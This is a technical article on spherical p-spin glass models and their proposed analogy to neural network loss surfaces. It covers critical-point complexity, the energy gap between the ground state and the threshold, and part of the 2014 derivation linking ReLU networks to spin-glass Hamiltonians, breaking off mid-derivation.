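# Spherical spin-glass models as an analogy for neural network loss surfaces, and the energy gap they predict

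## Background: random energy landscapes and the training of networks

A spherical spin glass is a random polynomial in many variables on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Physicists use it as a model of disordered magnets because, when the number of variables is large, they can calculate its lowest value and how many local minima and saddle points lie at each value. Training a neural network means searching for a low point of another complicated function of many variables. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues argued that under strong assumptions the two functions have the same form. If they are right, results about spin glasses also apply to networks, including the small gap between the function's lowest value and the lowest value that descent reaches in practice.

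### Training as descent on a loss

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In the networks at issue here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the adjustable part. Given n training examples x_i with correct answers y_i, the training loss is the average error

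$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where f_w is the network with weights w and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps, each one against the slope: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma \nabla L(w_t)$, with γ the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from one example or a small batch at a time, which makes each step cheaper and noisier.

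Both methods use only local information, so they can stop wherever the gradient is zero. Such a critical point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, distinguishes the cases. A small displacement with components v_i along the Hessian's eigenvectors changes the loss by $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i v_i^2$, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues, so the loss decreases along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue. The index of a critical point is its number of negative eigenvalues. A minimum has index 0, and the function 5x² − y² has a saddle of index 1 at the origin.

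Gradient descent does move away from a saddle, though it may take a long time about it. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, point out that the step along each eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue, so where the downward curvature is slight, descent crawls across a plateau and gives the illusion of having found a minimum. (They define the index as a fraction of the eigenvalues; here it is a count.)

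They also argue that a search in high dimensions mostly encounters saddles rather than minima. A random function of one variable has many minima and maxima and practically no saddles. With N variables, a minimum needs all N curvatures to be positive, and for a typical random function the ratio of saddles to minima grows exponentially with N. The physicists Bray and Dean calculated in 2007 that the Hessian at a critical point of a random Gaussian function has the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix, shifted by an amount that depends on the function's value there. The shift makes every eigenvalue positive near the bottom, but more and more of them are negative at higher values. High critical points are therefore almost all saddles, and the minima have values not far above the lowest one.

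### The puzzle of 2014

Choromanska and colleagues recall that the small networks trained around 1990 converged unreliably and earned a reputation for being "finicky", which helped push the field towards methods with convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. Researchers who later trained much larger networks with SGD found that repeated runs from different random starting weights ended with very similar performance, even though the loss was still non-convex and still had many local minima.

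No general theorem rules out bad local minima. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) examines why deep networks seem unaffected by them, and gives concrete data sets for which the loss has a strongly suboptimal local minimum. An explanation therefore has to be statistical and describe, for a large and typical instance, which minima are common and which of them descent reaches. Spin-glass theory offers results of this kind.

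### From disordered magnets to a random polynomial

In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom carries a spin σ_i equal to +1 or −1, and the energy is $-\sum J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$, summed over neighbouring pairs. A positive coupling J_ij lowers the energy when the two spins agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. If all couplings are positive, the spins align in the lowest-energy state, called the ground state, which is easy to find. A spin glass has couplings of both signs, drawn at random and held fixed while the spins move, which physicists call quenched disorder. Stein (2014), in *Frustration and Fluctuations in Systems with Quenched Disorder*, traces the model to a 1975 paper by Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson.

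If three spins form a triangle with two positive couplings and one negative, no choice of signs satisfies all three couplings. In 1977 Gérard Toulouse defined such loops as frustrated, meaning that the product of their couplings is negative. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, call frustration the main reason why disordered systems have so many metastable states, configurations in which a system can linger without being in its ground state. *Euclidean correlations in combinatorial optimization problems* (2020) describes a crude experiment that finds them, in which one picks a spin at random, flips it only if the flip lowers the energy, and repeats until no flip helps. In many systems, most of the configurations where this procedure stops have a different energy from the ground state. The procedure is essentially gradient descent with spin flips in place of small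 steps.

Two changes turn the magnet into the spherical model. The spins become real numbers, tied together only by the sum of their squares, and they interact p at a time instead of in pairs. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, write the energy, or Hamiltonian, as

$$H(\sigma)=\frac{1}{N^{(p-1)/2}}\;\sum_{i_1=1}^{N}\cdots\sum_{i_p=1}^{N}\sigma_{i_1}\cdots\sigma_{i_p}\,J_{i_1\dots i_p},\qquad \sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_N^2=N,$$

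with independent standard Gaussian coefficients J. The constraint puts σ on a sphere of radius √N. Without it there would be no lowest energy, since doubling every spin multiplies H by 2^p and makes a negative value more negative still.

The power of N in front of the sum sets the scale of the energy. At any one point of the sphere, the sum has variance $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^p = N^p$, and the prefactor divides this by $N^{p-1}$, leaving a variance of N. A point chosen in advance therefore has an energy of order √N, while the lowest energy on the whole sphere is of order N, which is why energies are usually given per spin. The covariance between the energies at two points σ and σ′ is N·R^p, where the overlap R is the inner product of σ and σ′ divided by N. The covariance depends only on the angle between the points, so no direction on the sphere is special, and much of the model's tractability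 comes from this symmetry. Some papers, such as *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), use half the variance, which divides every energy by √2.

### Two spins per term, and three

The case p = 2 needs nothing beyond linear algebra. Collect the coefficients into a symmetric matrix M with entries $(J_{ij}+J_{ji})/(2\sqrt N)$. The energy is then the quadratic form

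$$H(\sigma) = \sigma^{\top} M \sigma .$$

At a critical point, the energy has no slope along the sphere, so the gradient 2Mσ must be parallel to σ. This means Mσ = λσ, so the critical points are the eigenvectors of M, scaled to length √N. Each of the N eigenvectors gives two critical points, σ and −σ, for a total of 2N. The energy at each critical point is N times its eigenvalue.

With the eigenvalues ordered as λ_0 < λ_1 < … < λ_{N−1}, the curvature at a critical point for λ_k towards the j-th eigenvector is 2(λ_j − λ_k). This is negative for the k eigenvalues smaller than λ_k, so the index is k. With N = 3 and eigenvalues −1, 0 and 1, for example, the sphere has two minima at energy −3, two saddles of index 1 at energy 0 and two maxima at energy 3. For every N there are just two minima, at opposite points of the sphere and with the same energy, so both are global. Descent therefore cannot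 get trapped in a poor local minimum, although it may slow down near a saddle.

In *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 2-Spin Spherical Model*, Mehta, Hauenstein and colleagues (2014) added a random linear term, the counterpart of an external magnetic field, to the model and counted the critical points numerically. As the field grew, the average count fell from 2N towards 2 (one minimum and one maximum), in agreement with earlier theory. A field whose entries have a standard deviation of order N^(−1/6), which shrinks as the system grows, is enough to reduce the count from order N to order one.

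With p = 3 the gradient is quadratic in the spins, so the condition for a critical point is no longer an eigenvalue equation. Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) note in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* that this is the smallest pure model with exponentially many critical points. Auffinger and colleagues use the complexity, which is the growth rate per spin of the logarithm of the expected number of critical points below a given energy. It is positive over a range of energies for p ≥ 3, but never for p = 2. Listing all the critical points soon becomes impractical as the number of spins grows. Mehta, Stariolo and Kastner (2013), in *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 3-Spin Spherical Model*, computed all of them for systems of up to 20 spins.

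### Gaps, layers and climbs

Researchers use the words "gap" and "barrier" for several different quantities in this landscape, and the argument about neural networks depends on distinguishing them.

The *energy gap* is E_0 − E_∞, the difference per spin between the ground state, at energy −N·E_0, and a somewhat higher threshold, at −N·E_∞. Above the threshold, critical points of any fixed index are overwhelmingly unlikely, and practically every critical point is a saddle with a great many descending directions. For p = 3, Sagun and colleagues put the ground state at −1.657N and the threshold at −1.633N, so the gap is about 0.024 per spin, or 1.4 per cent of the depth of the ground state. In pure models, the threshold is also the energy at which the level set (all points with exactly that energy) breaks into separate pieces.

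Auffinger and colleagues proved that the gap between the ground state and the threshold is divided into layers. The boundaries are at −N·E_1, −N·E_2, −N·E_3 and so on, where the numbers E_k decrease to the limit E_∞, and critical points of index k or more are improbable below −N·E_k. The bottom layer, from −N·E_0 to −N·E_1, holds only minima. Saddles of index 1 can appear in the next layer, and saddles of index 2 in the one above that. The *layer spacings* E_k − E_{k+1} add up to the whole gap.

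The *climb* is how far a path must rise to get from one minimum to another. The path has to cross a pass, and the lowest pass is a saddle of index 1. Since such saddles are improbable below −N·E_1, the climb from the ground state to another minimum is at least N(E_0 − E_1), which grows in proportion to N. The actual height of the passes between deep minima is still a research question, and Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, develops two methods for estimating it.

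A landscape can have energy barriers between its minima even when there is no gap between the threshold and the ground state. At p = 2, the eigenvalues of M fill the interval from −√2 to √2 when N is large. The formula for the threshold also gives E_∞ = √2, so the threshold and the ground state coincide. A path from one of the two minima to the other still has to rise by N(λ_1 − λ_0).

Choromanska and colleagues use "energy barrier" both for the threshold, which Sagun and colleagues call the "floor", and for the climb between minima. They also state that a path from a minimum in the layer above −N·E_i to the global minimum must cross a barrier of at least N(E_0 − E_i). This is the distance from the global minimum up to −N·E_i, so it is a lower bound on the climb from the global minimum to the other minimum. The layers alone do not force such a climb on the way down, because a minimum near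 the threshold already lies higher than many of the saddles.

### What the analogy claims

Choromanska and colleagues claim that the training loss of a ReLU network with H layers of weights behaves like the energy of a spherical spin glass with p = H, with the weights as spins. Almost all critical points of low index would then lie in the narrow band between the ground state and the threshold. SGD would escape the high-index saddles above the band and stall near the threshold, because going deeper would take exponentially long. Different runs would end at different minima of nearly equal loss, all slightly worse than the global minimum. Small networks would lack this regularity, since the band sharpens only as the number of spins grows, which would explain the bad reputation of networks in the 1990s. Choromanska and colleagues add that missing the global minimum does not matter in practice,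 since it often overfits, matching the training data at the expense of new data.

Of these statements, only the one about the band is a theorem, and it concerns spin glasses. Applying it to networks requires assumptions of independence, redundancy and uniformity that Choromanska and colleagues themselves describe as "possibly unrealistic". They conjecture that SGD descends into the band, and their claims about performance on new data come from experiments. Sagun and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, were more cautious. They denied any direct equivalence and suggested that spin glasses and deep networks are two cases of some more general phenomenon. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later work has mostly stopped deriving explicit links and instead treats spin-glass-like functions as a tractable setting in which to study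 gradient descent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still list the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical architectures. They describe the minima of heavily overparameterised networks as connected valleys of near-zero loss, which would leave almost no climb between minima.

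## Counting the critical points of the spherical spin glass, 1992 to 2013

The band between the ground state and the threshold comes from counting the critical points of each index at each energy. Physicists did this in the 1990s with non-rigorous methods, and Auffinger and colleagues proved the results in a paper published in a journal in 2013. The same formulas give the size of the energy gap, which is small only when p is small.

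### The physicists' count

Crisanti and Sommers introduced the spherical p-spin model in 1992. An older version had spins of ±1, and they expected continuous spins to be easier to analyse without losing the main features. In *On the TAP approach to the Spherical p-spin SG Model* (1994), they counted the model's metastable states using the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equations, whose solutions give the average value of each spin at a given temperature. In the spherical model, every solution points in the direction of a critical point of the energy, so counting solutions amounts to counting critical points.

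Crisanti and Sommers found that the number of solutions with energy N·E grows like $e^{N g(E)}$, and gave an explicit formula for g. It is zero at a certain low energy and increases up to a threshold, above which they found no physical solutions. In the notation used here these two energies are −E_0 and −E_∞ per spin. (Theirs are smaller by a factor of √2, because they give the couplings half the variance.)

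The derivation did not separate minima from saddles, although only minima can be metastable states. Physicists also usually dropped the absolute value around a determinant in the calculation to make the integral manageable. Without the absolute value, each critical point counts as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its Hessian's determinant, and the total over the whole landscape is a topological constant. The example with N = 3 and two spins per term has two minima, two saddles and two maxima, so its total is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, the same as for every smooth landscape on an ordinary sphere.

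Cavagna, Giardina and Parisi (1997), in *On the stationary points of the TAP free energy*, resolved both points by computing a separate complexity for critical points with k descending directions. At any fixed energy below the threshold, minima exponentially outnumber saddles of every index. Nearly all the determinants at that energy are therefore positive, so the absolute value can safely be dropped when counting at a single energy.

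### The Kac–Rice formula

Auffinger and colleagues kept the absolute value and started from the Kac–Rice formula. The formula is easiest to see for a function f of one variable, whose critical points are the zeros of f′. Near such a zero, f′ is almost a straight line with slope f″, so it stays between −ε and ε over a stretch of length about 2ε/|f″|. Integrating |f″|/(2ε) over that stretch gives exactly 1, whatever the slope. The number of critical points is therefore the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the integral of |f″|/(2ε) over all x where |f′(x)| < ε.

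For a random function one takes the average of this expression. With many variables, the determinant of the Hessian replaces f″, and the mean number of critical points with index k and energy per spin in a set B is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Crt}_{N,k}(B)=\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\det\nabla^2 H(\sigma)|\;\mathbf 1\{H(\sigma)\in NB,\ \text{index}=k\}\;\Big|\;\nabla H(\sigma)=0\Big]\,\varphi_\sigma(0)\,d\sigma .$$

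The integral is over the sphere, the gradient and Hessian are taken along it, and φ_σ(0) is the probability density of the gradient at σ, evaluated at zero. The indicator **1** equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The formula replaces a search of the whole landscape with a calculation at one point. Since no direction on the sphere is special, the integrand has the same value everywhere, and the integral is that value times the area of the sphere. Calculating that value requires only the joint distribution of the energy, the gradient and the Hessian at a single point.

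### The Hessian and the threshold

All three are Gaussian. Chen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model*, list their variances on the sphere of radius √N. The energy has variance N, and each of the N − 1 components of the gradient has variance p. The gradient is independent of both the energy and the Hessian, so requiring it to be zero does not change their distribution. The energy and the Hessian, however, depend on each other. At a point of energy Nu,

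$$\nabla^2 H=\sqrt{p(p-1)}\;G-pu\,I ,$$

where I is the identity matrix and G is a random symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, of variance 1/N off the diagonal and 2/N on it. Probabilists call this distribution the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble.

The shift −pu comes from the curvature of the sphere. A short step of length s along the sphere ends a distance s²/(2√N) inside the plane that touches the sphere at the starting point. Because every term of H is a product of p spins, H scales as the p-th power of the distance from the centre, and its outward slope is pH/√N, or pu√N. Moving inwards by s²/(2√N) changes the energy by −pu·s²/2, which is the effect of a curvature of −pu in every direction. When u is negative, this curvature is upward, and it is stronger at lower energies. For p = 2, the shift gives the earlier result that the curvatures at an eigenvector are 2(λ_j − λ_k).

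When N is large, the eigenvalues of G fill the interval from −2 to 2, with the density $\sqrt{4-\lambda^2}/(2\pi)$, whose graph is a semicircle once one rescales the vertical axis. The eigenvalues of the Hessian then fill a semicircle of radius $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$ centred at −pu. Its lower edge is above zero if

$$-pu>2\sqrt{p(p-1)},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad -u>2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}=E_\infty .$$

For p = 3, the semicircle of curvatures has radius 4.90 and is centred at 3|u|, so its lower edge reaches zero at the threshold, |u| = 1.633. At lower energies, a typical critical point has only positive curvatures and is a minimum. At higher energies, part of the semicircle lies below zero, and its share of the total area is the fraction of directions that lead down. This fraction is one half at u = 0, about 20 per cent halfway to the threshold, and 1.9 per cent nine tenths of the way there. Just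 above the threshold, only a small fraction of a saddle's directions lead down, but the number of these directions, called the index, still grows with N.

A minimum above the threshold would need a matrix in which a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues depart from the semicircle. The probability of this is of order $e^{-cN^2}$ for some constant c > 0, while the number of critical points grows only exponentially in N. The same argument applies to critical points of any fixed index k, because part of the semicircle lies below zero and allowing k negative eigenvalues accounts for too few of them. Auffinger and colleagues conclude that the probability of finding even one critical point of a given fixed index more than εN above −N·E_∞ also falls like $e^{-cN^2}$.

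### How many critical points at each energy

To get the mean number of critical points near energy Nu, multiply the factors in the Kac–Rice formula and keep only what is exponential in N. The area of the sphere is about $(2\pi e)^{N/2}$ and the density of a zero gradient is about $(2\pi p)^{-N/2}$, which together make $(e/p)^{N/2}$. The probability density of the energy contributes $e^{-Nu^2/2}$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is N times the average of log|λ| over the shifted semicircle. Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the compact form in the paper by Chen and colleagues, for u ≤ 0:

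$$\Theta_p(u)=\tfrac12\log(p-1)+\tfrac12+\Omega\!\left(\frac{2u}{E_\infty}\right)-\frac{u^2}{2},\qquad \Omega(x)=\int_{-2}^{2}\log|\lambda-x|\,\frac{\sqrt{4-\lambda^2}}{2\pi}\,d\lambda .$$

This is the complexity: the mean number of critical points with energy below Nu grows like $e^{N\Theta_p(u)}$. Working out the integral gives the version that Auffinger and colleagues state,

$$\Theta_p(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\log(p-1)-\dfrac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2-I_1(u), & u\le -E_\infty,\\[2mm] \tfrac12\log(p-1)-\dfrac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2, & -E_\infty\le u\le 0,\\[2mm] \tfrac12\log(p-1), & u\ge 0,\end{cases}$$

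with

$$I_1(u)=\frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_{E_\infty}^{|u|}\sqrt{z^2-E_\infty^2}\;dz .$$

The function stops growing at u = 0 because it is cumulative and the critical points are densest at energy zero. For p = 2 the final value is ½ log 1 = 0, as expected for a landscape with only 2N critical points. For p = 3 it is ½ log 2, so the total grows like $2^{N/2}$. Auffinger and colleagues also calculated the factor in front of the exponential, which is about 3.2√N for p = 3. With 20 spins, this gives an average of roughly 14,600 critical points.

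### Saddles of each index, and the layers

To separate the indices, Auffinger and colleagues derived an exact identity for every N:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Crt}_{N,k}(B)=2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,(p-1)^{N/2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-N\frac{p-2}{2p}\lambda_k^2}\;\mathbf 1\Big\{\lambda_k\in\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{2(p-1)}}\,B\Big\}\Big].$$

Here λ_0 ≤ λ_1 ≤ … are the eigenvalues of an N × N random matrix of the same kind as G, scaled to fill the interval from −√2 to √2. The determinant, which is a product of the distances |λ_i − x| between the eigenvalues and a number x proportional to the energy, no longer appears. The joint density of the eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix already contains the distance between every pair of them, so the extra product is what one more eigenvalue at x would contribute. The rescaled energy therefore behaves like an eigenvalue of a slightly larger matrix. If the critical point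 has index k, then k eigenvalues lie below this one, so it is λ_k.

Below the threshold, λ_k has to lie outside the semicircle, and so do the k eigenvalues smaller than it. Each of these k + 1 displacements has a probability of about $e^{-N I_1(u)}$, which gives the complexity for index k:

$$\Theta_{k,p}(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\log(p-1)-\dfrac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2-(k+1)\,I_1(u), & u\le -E_\infty,\\[2mm] \tfrac12\log(p-1)-\dfrac{p-2}{p}, & u\ge -E_\infty.\end{cases}$$

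For k = 0 and u ≤ −E_∞ this equals Θ_p, because nearly all the critical points there are minima. Saddles of index 1 are rarer than minima of the same energy by a factor of $e^{-N I_1(u)}$, which agrees with what Cavagna and colleagues had found.

Choromanska and colleagues misprint the constant in the second line when they restate this function for networks. They give its last term as (p−2)/(4(p−1)), omitting the factor u² = E_∞² = 4(p−1)/p that makes the two lines meet at the threshold. With that factor the term is (p−2)/p, as Auffinger and colleagues have it. For p = 3 the constant is 0.0132, whereas the misprint gives 0.2216. The mean number of minima for p = 3 therefore grows only like $e^{0.0132N}$. Ignoring slower factors, that is a handful of minima for 100 spins and about half a million for 1,000. There are about $e^{N/3}$ critical points in all for every minimum.

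The layers follow from setting Θ_{k,p}(−E_k) = 0. Below −N·E_k, the mean number of critical points of index k shrinks exponentially. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one such point exists is no larger than this mean, so it shrinks exponentially too. Together with the result above the threshold, this confines the critical points of each fixed index k to the band from −N·E_k to −N·E_∞.

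For p = 3, where the band runs from E_0 ≈ 1.657 to E_∞ ≈ 1.633, a numerical solution gives E_1 ≈ 1.653, E_2 ≈ 1.650 and E_3 ≈ 1.648. The bottom layer is 0.004 deep per spin, about a sixth of the gap. Each layer above it is thinner than the one below, and for large k the distance E_k − E_∞ shrinks like k^(−2/3).

### The gap widens with p

In the course of their proof, Auffinger and colleagues reduce the condition for E_0 to an equation in one unknown, a > 1:

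$$(a-1)^2+p(a-1)=p\,a\log a,\qquad E_0=\frac{a+p-1}{\sqrt{ap}} .$$

The table gives numerical solutions of this equation. The share in the fifth column is the gap divided by E_0, with depth measured from energy zero, the average over the sphere. The last column is the growth rate of the mean number of minima, ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)/p.

| p | E_∞ | E_0 | Gap E_0 − E_∞ | Share of depth | Growth rate of minima |
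|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 0.024 | 1.4% | 0.013 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 0.062 | 3.5% | 0.049 |
| 5 | 1.789 | 1.888 | 0.099 | 5.3% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 0.238 | 11.1% | 0.299 |
| 100 | 1.990 | 2.731 | 0.741 | 27.1% | 1.318 |

The threshold E_∞ never reaches 2, however large p is, whereas E_0 grows without limit. For large p, the root a is much larger than p, and the equation reduces to a ≈ p log a. This makes a/p approximately log p, and E_0 approximately √(a/p), so

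$$E_0\sim\sqrt{\log p}\qquad (p\to\infty).$$

A rough argument gives the same result. The lowest of M independent Gaussian numbers with variance N is about −√(2N log M). If the landscape had $(p-1)^{N/2}$ independent energies, as many as it has critical points, the lowest would be −N√(log(p−1)). The approach to the limit is slow, as √(log 100) is only 2.15, compared with 2.73 in the table.

In the analogy, p is the number of layers of weights, so the gap grows as layers are added. Choromanska and colleagues describe the minima in the band as close to the global minimum, which is fair for three layers but only holds for small p. A descent that stopped at the threshold would reach 89 per cent of the available depth with ten layers and 73 per cent with a hundred. Increasing the number of spins, N, makes low-index critical points above the band rarer, but it does not bring the threshold nearer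 to the ground state, because the width of the band per spin stays the same.

### From the mean count to the typical landscape

The results so far concern the mean number of critical points over random landscapes, which can be far from the typical number. Suppose that a landscape has $e^{2N}$ minima in some range of energies with probability $e^{-N}$, and otherwise none. The mean number is then $e^{N}$, even though almost all landscapes have no minima in that range when $N$ is large. A large mean therefore doesn't imply that a typical landscape has any critical points, although a mean near zero does imply, by Markov's inequality, that almost all landscapes have none.

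Rare events can dominate the mean number of critical points. For some mixed models, the mean number below a certain level is exponentially large while the probability that there are any tends to zero. Chen and colleagues give an even more extreme example, a pure model whose coefficients are coin flips of ±1 instead of Gaussian numbers. With probability $2^{-N^p}$, every coefficient is +1. The energy is then proportional to the p-th power of the sum of the spins, so every point where that sum is zero is critical. There are infinitely many such points, so the mean is infinite even though this event is too unlikely ever to be observed.

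Their main theorem shows that a Gaussian part in each coefficient, however small, restores the usual growth rate of the mean count, provided the rest of the coefficient has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in a precise sense (coin flips qualify). They also report a construction by Kim in which the coefficients match the first 2p moments of a Gaussian but the mean count still grows faster than usual over a range of energies. These results matter to the analogy because its coefficients stand for input data, which need not be Gaussian.

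Auffinger and colleagues' mean count gave only a lower bound on the ground state energy, since the mean number of critical points below −N·E_0 tends to zero. To show that the energy actually gets down to −N·E_0, they needed the Parisi formula, an independent result about the model at positive temperature, and their proof covered only even p.

Subag (2015), in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*, closed the question for pure models by computing the second moment, the mean of the squared count. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2017.) If X is the number of critical points below Nu, Chebyshev's inequality gives

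$$\mathbb{P}\left(\left|\frac{X}{\mathbb{E}X}-1\right|>\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{(\mathbb{E}X)^2}-1\right).$$

Subag proved that for every p ≥ 3 and every u between −E_0 and −E_∞, the ratio on the right tends to 1, so the count in almost every landscape is close to its mean.

The square of the count is the number of pairs of critical points, so Subag applied the Kac–Rice formula to pairs with a given overlap r. The calculation now contains the determinants of two correlated random matrices, and the identity that had removed the single determinant no longer applies. Subag bounded them using the fact that a random matrix departs from the semicircle with probability of only $e^{-cN^2}$, too small to affect anything that is exponential in N. It turns out that pairs at right angles, with r = 0, are by far the most numerous as long as

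$$|u|<\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}{p-2}\log(p-1)} .$$

At r = 0 the energies of the two points are independent, and the number of pairs is the square of the mean. The condition holds down to the ground state, but only by a small margin. For p = 3, the right-hand side is 1.665 and E_0 is 1.657.

One consequence is that the ground-state energy of every pure model with p ≥ 3 is −N·E_0. This follows without the Parisi formula, because if the typical number of critical points just above that level is exponentially large, at least one exists. Subag showed that, above the threshold, the second moment of the number of critical points and the square of its mean have the same exponential growth rate. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) adds that Subag and Ofer Zeitouni have since proved the sharper statement above the threshold too, for p ≥ 32.

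The two also described the lowest critical values, which form a Poisson process. The values are scattered independently, with a density that rises exponentially with energy. The slope of the complexity at −E_0 sets the rate of this rise. For p = 3 the rate is 0.625, so the expected number of minima grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each unit of energy above the ground state, and a unit is tiny compared with the ground state's depth of 1.657N. Many minima therefore have almost the same energy as the ground state, and they lie in directions almost at right angles to its own. Moving between any two of them still requires an energy climb of at least about 0.004N.

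The theorem about pairs concerns critical points of all indices together. Nearly all of those below the threshold are minima, so the theorem determines the number of minima there, but not the number of saddles of index 1, 2 or 3, which are too rare to affect the total. Auffinger and colleagues conjectured that the lowest saddle of index k lies at about −N·E_k, but their theorem only rules out saddles of index k below that level.

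### Gaussian functions in flat space

Dauphin and colleagues applied to networks the result that almost all high-energy critical points are saddles. That result concerns random functions defined on ordinary N-dimensional space, not on a sphere. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) studied a random Gaussian function in a region of this space, with a covariance that depends only on the distance between two points. They computed the mean number of critical points as a function of the energy per dimension ε and the fraction α of descending directions.

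The eigenvalues of the Hessian again form a semicircle of fixed radius. For an ordinary Gaussian random matrix, moving the centre of the semicircle is prohibitively rare, with a probability of order $e^{-cN^2}$. For the Hessian of a random function it costs only a factor that is exponential in N, so critical points with quite different values of α can all occur in exponential numbers. Typical critical points are minima below a critical energy ε_c. Slightly above it, the typical fraction of descending directions is

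$$\alpha\approx\frac{4\sqrt2}{3\pi}\left|\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_c}{\epsilon_c}\right|^{3/2},$$

and at high enough energies nearly all critical points are maxima.

In the pure spherical model, the energy fixes the centre of the semicircle at exactly −pu, so minima cannot occur above the threshold. In flat space, the energy generally fixes the centre only on average. Bray and Dean found that most minima there lie at an energy ε_m that is usually higher than ε_c, the level above which saddles outnumber minima. The sharp upper edge of the band is therefore a property of the pure model and not of random functions in general.

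The number of critical points also depends on the size of the region. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, let the volume grow with the dimension at different speeds and found three regimes. If the volume grows slowly, the mean number of critical points of a given index shrinks exponentially. At intermediate speeds, the numbers grow above a single critical level, which is the same for every index. Layers like those on the sphere, with a different level for each index, appear only in the third regime.

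### From counting minima to predicting descent

These theorems describe which critical points exist. Determining which of them a descent algorithm reaches requires a further argument.

In 1994, Crisanti and Sommers argued that a system evolving in time should spend its time among the metastable states at the threshold, because these exponentially outnumber all the others combined. This agreed with a calculation of the dynamics that they and Horner had published in 1993. However, the argument uses only the number of states, so it assumes that each state takes up about the same share of the sphere. The probability that descent from a random starting point ends in a given minimum is the share of the sphere occupied by its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, and the complexity contains no information about basins.

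For small p, modest differences in basin width could overturn the conclusion. With p = 3, minima near the threshold outnumber those near the ground state by a factor of about $e^{0.0132N}$. In N dimensions, widening a region by 1.3 per cent in every direction increases its volume by the same factor. If the basins of the deepest minima were wider than the others by more than that, most descents would end near the ground state. At p = 10, the deep basins would have to be 35 per cent wider.

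Choromanska and colleagues also draw conclusions about paths from the number of critical points when they explain why descent cannot go deeper. They note that saddles are exponentially rarer than minima in the band, and infer that a path out of a minimum must climb to the threshold, where the two are equally common, to have a decent chance of getting through. But one low saddle nearby is enough for a path to get out, and we cannot work out the height of the nearest saddle from the total numbers of saddles and minima. They rely on simulations for the claim that gradient descent gets trapped near −N·E_∞ in the first place.

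Bray and Dean met the same difficulty when they compared the formula for Gaussian functions with simulations of glass-forming liquids. Researchers who run such simulations look for critical points near configurations that the liquid has reached. They mostly find that the fraction of descending directions increases in proportion to the energy, but the formula has a power of 3/2. Bray and Dean suggest that liquids may have a different kind of landscape, or that a search starting from an equilibrated liquid finds a biased sample of the critical points, whereas the Kac–Rice formula weights them all equally.

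## From a ReLU network to a spin-glass energy: the derivation of 2014

Choromanska and colleagues posted their derivation in 2014 and published it in 2015. It starts from the output of a ReLU network for a single input and ends with the Hamiltonian of the spherical p-spin model, where p equals the number H of weight layers. The first step is an exact identity. Every later step replaces part of the network with something simpler, in most cases without an estimate of the error. To show what each replacement changes, this section uses a network small enough to count by hand, with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output (10-10-10-1), so H = 3.

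### The output as a sum over paths

The output of a ReLU is max(s, 0) = a·s, where s is its weighted sum and a is 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Writing every unit this way and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$Y = q\sum_{\pi} A_\pi\,X_\pi\,w_{\pi,1}\,w_{\pi,2}\cdots w_{\pi,H}.$$

The sum runs over every path π from an input to the output, and the number of paths is the product of the widths of all the layers. Each path contributes its starting input X_π multiplied by the weights w_{π,k} along it in layers k = 1 to H. The factor A_π is 1 if the path is active, meaning that every unit on it has a positive sum, and 0 otherwise. The constant q only sets the scale. The small network has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths and 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 weights.

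Y is a piecewise polynomial of degree H in the weights, because the factors A_π depend on the input and the weights. When a unit's sum changes sign, all the paths through that unit switch on or off together. X_π is the same for all paths that start at the same input, so the 1,000 terms contain only ten different inputs, each appearing 100 times.

### Path activity as a coin flip

Choromanska and colleagues next treat the A_π as random variables that equal 1 with the same probability ρ on every path, independently of the inputs. Averaging over them leaves

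$$\mathbb{E}_A[Y] = q\rho\sum_{\pi} X_\pi\,w_{\pi,1}\,w_{\pi,2}\cdots w_{\pi,H}.$$

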